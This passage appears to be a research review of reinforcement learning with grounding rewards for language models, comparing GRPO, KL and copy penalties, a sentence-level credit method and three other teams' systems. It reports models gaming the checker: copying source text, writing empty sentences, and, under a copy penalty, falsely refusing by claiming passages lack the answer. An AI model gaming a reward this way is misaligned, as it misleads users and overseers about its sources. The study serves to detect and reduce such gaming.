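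With plain GRPO, 81% of the final answers contained no sentences in the model's own words, although the prompt told it to write that way. The answers shrank to about a fifth of their original length. Dropping the sentences most likely to be unsupported raises the expected share of supported ones, whereas dropping sentences at random doesn't. For example, an answer with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence earns a reward of 2/3, and deleting the unsupported sentence raises the reward to 1.

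In the last row, the researchers trained the model on pairs of answers in which the better-supported one copied at most two percentage points more than the other. Copying still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

Llama-3.1-8B earned the reward differently under plain GRPO. It copied only 4.6% of its words and mostly wrote sentences such as "A film was made." Its reward reached 99.8, while its exact-match score fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

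### Penalties that move the problem

The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying at its original level, but the model refused more questions and wrote shorter, less informative answers. The collapse under plain GRPO is a worst case, because Pham and colleagues describe GRPO with a KL penalty as the standard recipe. Even with the penalty, the share of copied words, averaged over five sets of questions, rose from 38.0% to 41.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 49.4% in Llama-3.2-3B.

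They argue that no other penalty strength would solve the problem. The ideal model weights each answer by e^(R/β), so whatever raises R becomes more likely at any strength β. A stronger penalty would shrink both the shortcut and the gain in reward. This is a sound argument that no strength would remove the shortcut completely, but a developer might still accept a smaller gain to get a much smaller shortcut. The experiments with a penalty used only one strength, 0.04.

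A copy penalty discourages the shortcut by subtracting a multiple of the copied share from the reward. The researchers set the multiple to the gap s_c − s_a measured on the training questions, which cancels the advantage of copying on average. Qwen3.5-9B stopped copying but began to write "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question." Such refusals copy nothing and often pass the checker. The model gave them to 64.5% of ASQA's questions and to 95.4% of those in ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations.

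### Credit for single sentences

GRPO contributes to the problem by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so a high reward reinforces copied and empty sentences too. Pham and colleagues took answers written by the untrained models and calculated which sentences GRPO would make more likely and which less likely. Among the sentences it would affect, GRPO would make 72.0% of the copied sentences more likely, and 75.5% of the sentences that were authored, informative and supported.

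Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A copied or vacuous sentence gets zero. Any other sentence gets a credit that depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

credit = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5)

The credit is 0 when p is 0.5 or less, and rises to 0.58 at p = 0.75, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. ASC then turns credits into advantages the way GRPO does with rewards, except that it compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group's eight answers.

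Suppose the question is when the library reopened, and a very small group contains four sentences. The first repeats the source word for word: "The library closed in March 2019 for roof repairs and reopened in June 2020." The second is "The library reopened", the third puts the reopening in 2021, and the fourth is "Readers could return from June 2020", which the checker passes with a probability of 0.9. The credits are 0, 0, 0 and 0.85, so the first three sentences each get an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth gets +1.73. Training would make the accurate quotation less likely to the same degree as the false date. Such a reward may suit a product meant to explain things in plain words, but it would be a strange choice for legal research. Pham and colleagues accept that plain faithfulness rewards already serve applications where quotations are wanted.

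They trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which they did not use in training. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B, with a KL penalty in every training run. The "sentence reward" also scores sentences one at a time but does not test for copied or vacuous ones.

| Training | Authored sentences that are unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
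|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| Share of supported sentences | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| The same with a copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

Across the twenty combinations of model and question set, ASC cut the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported sentences per answer by a median of 46%. The other methods reduced the error rate almost as much (31–36%), so ASC's main advantage over them is the larger number of supported sentences.

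The median for errors comes from Gemma-4-31B, a language model that was not used in training. The median for supported sentences comes from MiniCheck-Flan-T5, which belongs to the same series as the checker in the reward and so may share some of that checker's mistakes. But by Gemma's count, too, every model wrote more supported sentences of its own after ASC training. AlignScore, which other developers built, passed a larger share of authored sentences after training than before in 19 of the 20 combinations.

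Two annotators also compared sentences without knowing which model had written them. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they read one authored sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC version's (p = 0.01), a cut of a quarter. Gemma's figures for the same model on ELI5 are 27.9% and 17.4%, a cut of more than a third. The improvement is therefore real but probably smaller than the one measured with Gemma. The Gemma check was also lenient, since it counted a sentence as an error only if Gemma's probability of answering "yes" was below 3.5 in ten billion. The researchers chose this threshold because it agreed best with human labels on another dataset.

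Overall answer quality improved less clearly. Two LLM judges rated ASC's answers about level with the original models', while the annotators preferred ASC's in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12. ASC also taught the models to answer when they should decline. On questions the original model had rightly refused, ASC's answers won only 32% of comparisons with the refusal. ASC's copy test matches exact words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. However, ASC produced fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations. Each competing method had a single training run, as did ASC on the two Llama models.

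### A wrong verdict and an incomplete objective

When a model copies a sentence from a passage and the checker passes it, the checker's pass is correct, because a passage entails its own sentences. The problem is that the reward measures only support, while the developers also wanted informative answers in the model's own words.

A more accurate checker would still reward copying. In RAGTruth, human annotators marked errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of authored ones. (A copied sentence can contain an error because only half of its words need to match.) If these annotators replaced the checker, s_c − s_a would be about 0.10, close to the 0.11 for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. A perfect checker would pass every verbatim sentence, so R would be s_a + ρ(1 − s_a) for answers that copy whole sentences. Copying would then raise the reward for any model that makes mistakes in its own sentences.

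A checker can also give a wrong verdict, and when it passes an unsupported claim, training makes that claim more likely. A better checker would fix this failure but not an incomplete objective, which needs a different reward. Checkers' bias toward wording that overlaps with the source can add to the incentive to copy, because it lowers s_a for supported sentences in new words. On answers from two of the untrained models, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B passed 91.4% of the authored sentences that stayed closest to the passages and 74.8% of the most distant ones. Some of that gap must reflect actual errors, since sentences further from the source contain more of them.

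### Unsupported claims that pass

In the summarisation experiment, people and the NLI model used for the reward judged the same system, so comparing their verdicts gives evidence of how often the model was wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the NLI model passed 63.9% of summaries and the raters accepted 27.3%. The difference means that at least 36.6% of all summaries passed despite being unsupported. With the weaker KL penalty, this figure was at least 38.1%.

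So the share of summaries with undetected errors hardly changed, while the share with any error fell from 72.7% to 43.4%. Training removed most of the errors the NLI model could catch and left those it couldn't. This made the NLI model much less useful for testing this system. Its false positive rate, measured against the raters, rose from about half (assuming it passed nearly all the supported summaries) to at least 88%. These figures are approximate because the pass rates cover the whole test set while the ratings cover only 100 articles, and because the raters applied a stricter standard than the NLI model had learned.

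Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries that most raters had rejected. In 28 of them the problem was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or role, and the NLI model had passed most of these. For example, one article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The researchers think this description is correct and suspect that the NLI model relied on information from its own training, which would be attestation bias in a training reward. But the original model already added such details, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught the model to add them.

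The copy penalty experiment comes closer to showing a learned error. Training raised Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate on ASQA's 948 questions from 6.1% to 64.5%, or about 611 refusals. Gemma judged that the passages contained the answer to 663 of the questions, so at least 326 of the refusals falsely stated that the passages lacked the answer. A perfect checker would have flagged all of these statements, but the model's average reward was still 92.0, which would have been impossible if the checker had flagged most of them. The model had therefore learned to make a false statement about its source because the checker let it pass.

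The evaluators missed these statements too. On ASQA, Gemma rejected only 1.5% of this model's authored sentences, or about twenty, so it must have passed nearly all the false refusals. Gemma had labelled those questions as answerable, but it judged each sentence in a separate prompt that didn't include the question. The copy penalty's average error rate is as low as 0.9% partly because the evaluators missed these statements.

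Anyone who reads a few answers will at least notice false refusals. The same experiments give more reassuring evidence about errors within real answers. Under Gemma's verdicts, training on the plain share of supported sentences lowered the average error rate of authored sentences in all four models.

### Systems that became better grounded

Other teams have reported large improvements from similar rewards, but the strength of this evidence depends on who judged the results. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to diagnose heart disease from hospital records and to answer bar exam questions. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presented FaithRL, a method for small models that reason before they answer. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trained an agent that searches the medical literature and cites what it finds. All three teams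 also rewarded correct answers.

| System | Checker in the reward | Evaluator of support | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvidenceRL (Llama-3.2-3B, heart disease) | A biomedical NLI model | The same model, with a second NLI model as a check | Correct and supported diagnoses: 31.8% to 61.6% |
| FaithRL (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | HHEM-2.1, Vectara's detector | Qwen3-32B | Supported answers: 66.2% to 79.8% |
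| MedAgent-R1 (Qwen2.5-7B) | An NLI model built on DeBERTa | GPT-5.5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and two physicians as checks | Claims without a supporting citation: 16.5% to 4.7% |

EvidenceRL has the least independent evaluation. Its main results count a diagnosis as supported if the reasoning behind it passes the same NLI model that was used in the reward. Tamo and colleagues also rescored five models with a different NLI model. By that measure, training raised the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by 1 to 16 points, compared with 5 to 30 points under the original NLI model. They attribute the smaller gains to the second NLI model's lack of biomedical training. The gains would also be smaller if the trained models had partly learned to write text that the original NLI model scores as supported, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

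Much of the headline gain also comes from better diagnoses. Llama-3.2-3B's share of correct diagnoses rose from about 44% to 70%. If the proportion of correct diagnoses that were supported had stayed at its original 72.5%, the share of all diagnoses that were both correct and supported would still have risen to 51%. The grounding reward seems to help too. The average grounding score was 0.56 after training for correctness and format alone and 0.77 with the full reward, though both scores came from the same NLI model used in the reward.

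FaithRL's judge, Qwen3-32B, is a separate program from its checker, but it belongs to the same family as two of the three models it judged, and the third is also built on a Qwen model. The gains for the other two were small, from 81.3% to 83.5% and from 90.1% to 91.5%.

The method rewards each supported sentence in a model's reasoning if the final answer is correct. This objective was also incomplete. When asked whether the director of *Wild City* or of *Codine* was born earlier, one model repeatedly stated who had directed each film and never compared the birth dates. The repeated sentences were supported, so each one earned a reward. Nie and colleagues added penalties for repeated word sequences and for sentences that closely resemble earlier ones. The share of supported answers was 79.8% with both penalties, 74.1% without the first, and 77.9% without the second.

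The strongest evidence comes from MedAgent-R1, whose reward gives no credit for a correct answer unless every claim in the explanation cites a retrieved passage that entails it with a probability above 0.7. When Chen and colleagues instead used a reward that ignores the explanation, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims without a supporting citation nearly doubled, from 16.5% to 31.8%. With MedAgent-R1's reward, accuracy rose to 75.1% and that share fell to 4.7%.

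A checker with known flaws can therefore be much better than none. The NLI model's training data included MNLI and SciTail, two of the datasets whose labels a classifier can partly guess from the hypothesis alone, yet the improvement also appeared when measured by judges that weren't used in the reward. FaithRL's results for one model also support this conclusion. Rewarding only correct answers lowered Qwen3-1.7B's share of supported answers from 90.1% to 81.8%, though the same reward raised the DeepSeek model's share.

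Two physicians reviewed 300 of the agent's cited claims and found 29.9% unsupported under the answer-only reward and 5.2% under the full reward. Chen and colleagues had oversampled claims that GPT-5.5 labeled unsupported, so it is odd that the physicians' rates are so close to GPT-5.5's overall rates. They treat the review as confirming only the direction and approximate size of the difference.

The researchers also looked for the shortcuts that appeared in the other experiments. The overlap between the agent's sentences and the evidence rose slightly after training, from 0.31 to 0.34 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word order. The sentences contained about as many specific medical terms as under the answer-only reward. To test whether the agent used its evidence, they replaced the retrieved passages with passages for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell by about 17 points for the agent trained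 with the full reward and by 5 points for the one trained only on answers, so the first relied much more on what it retrieved.
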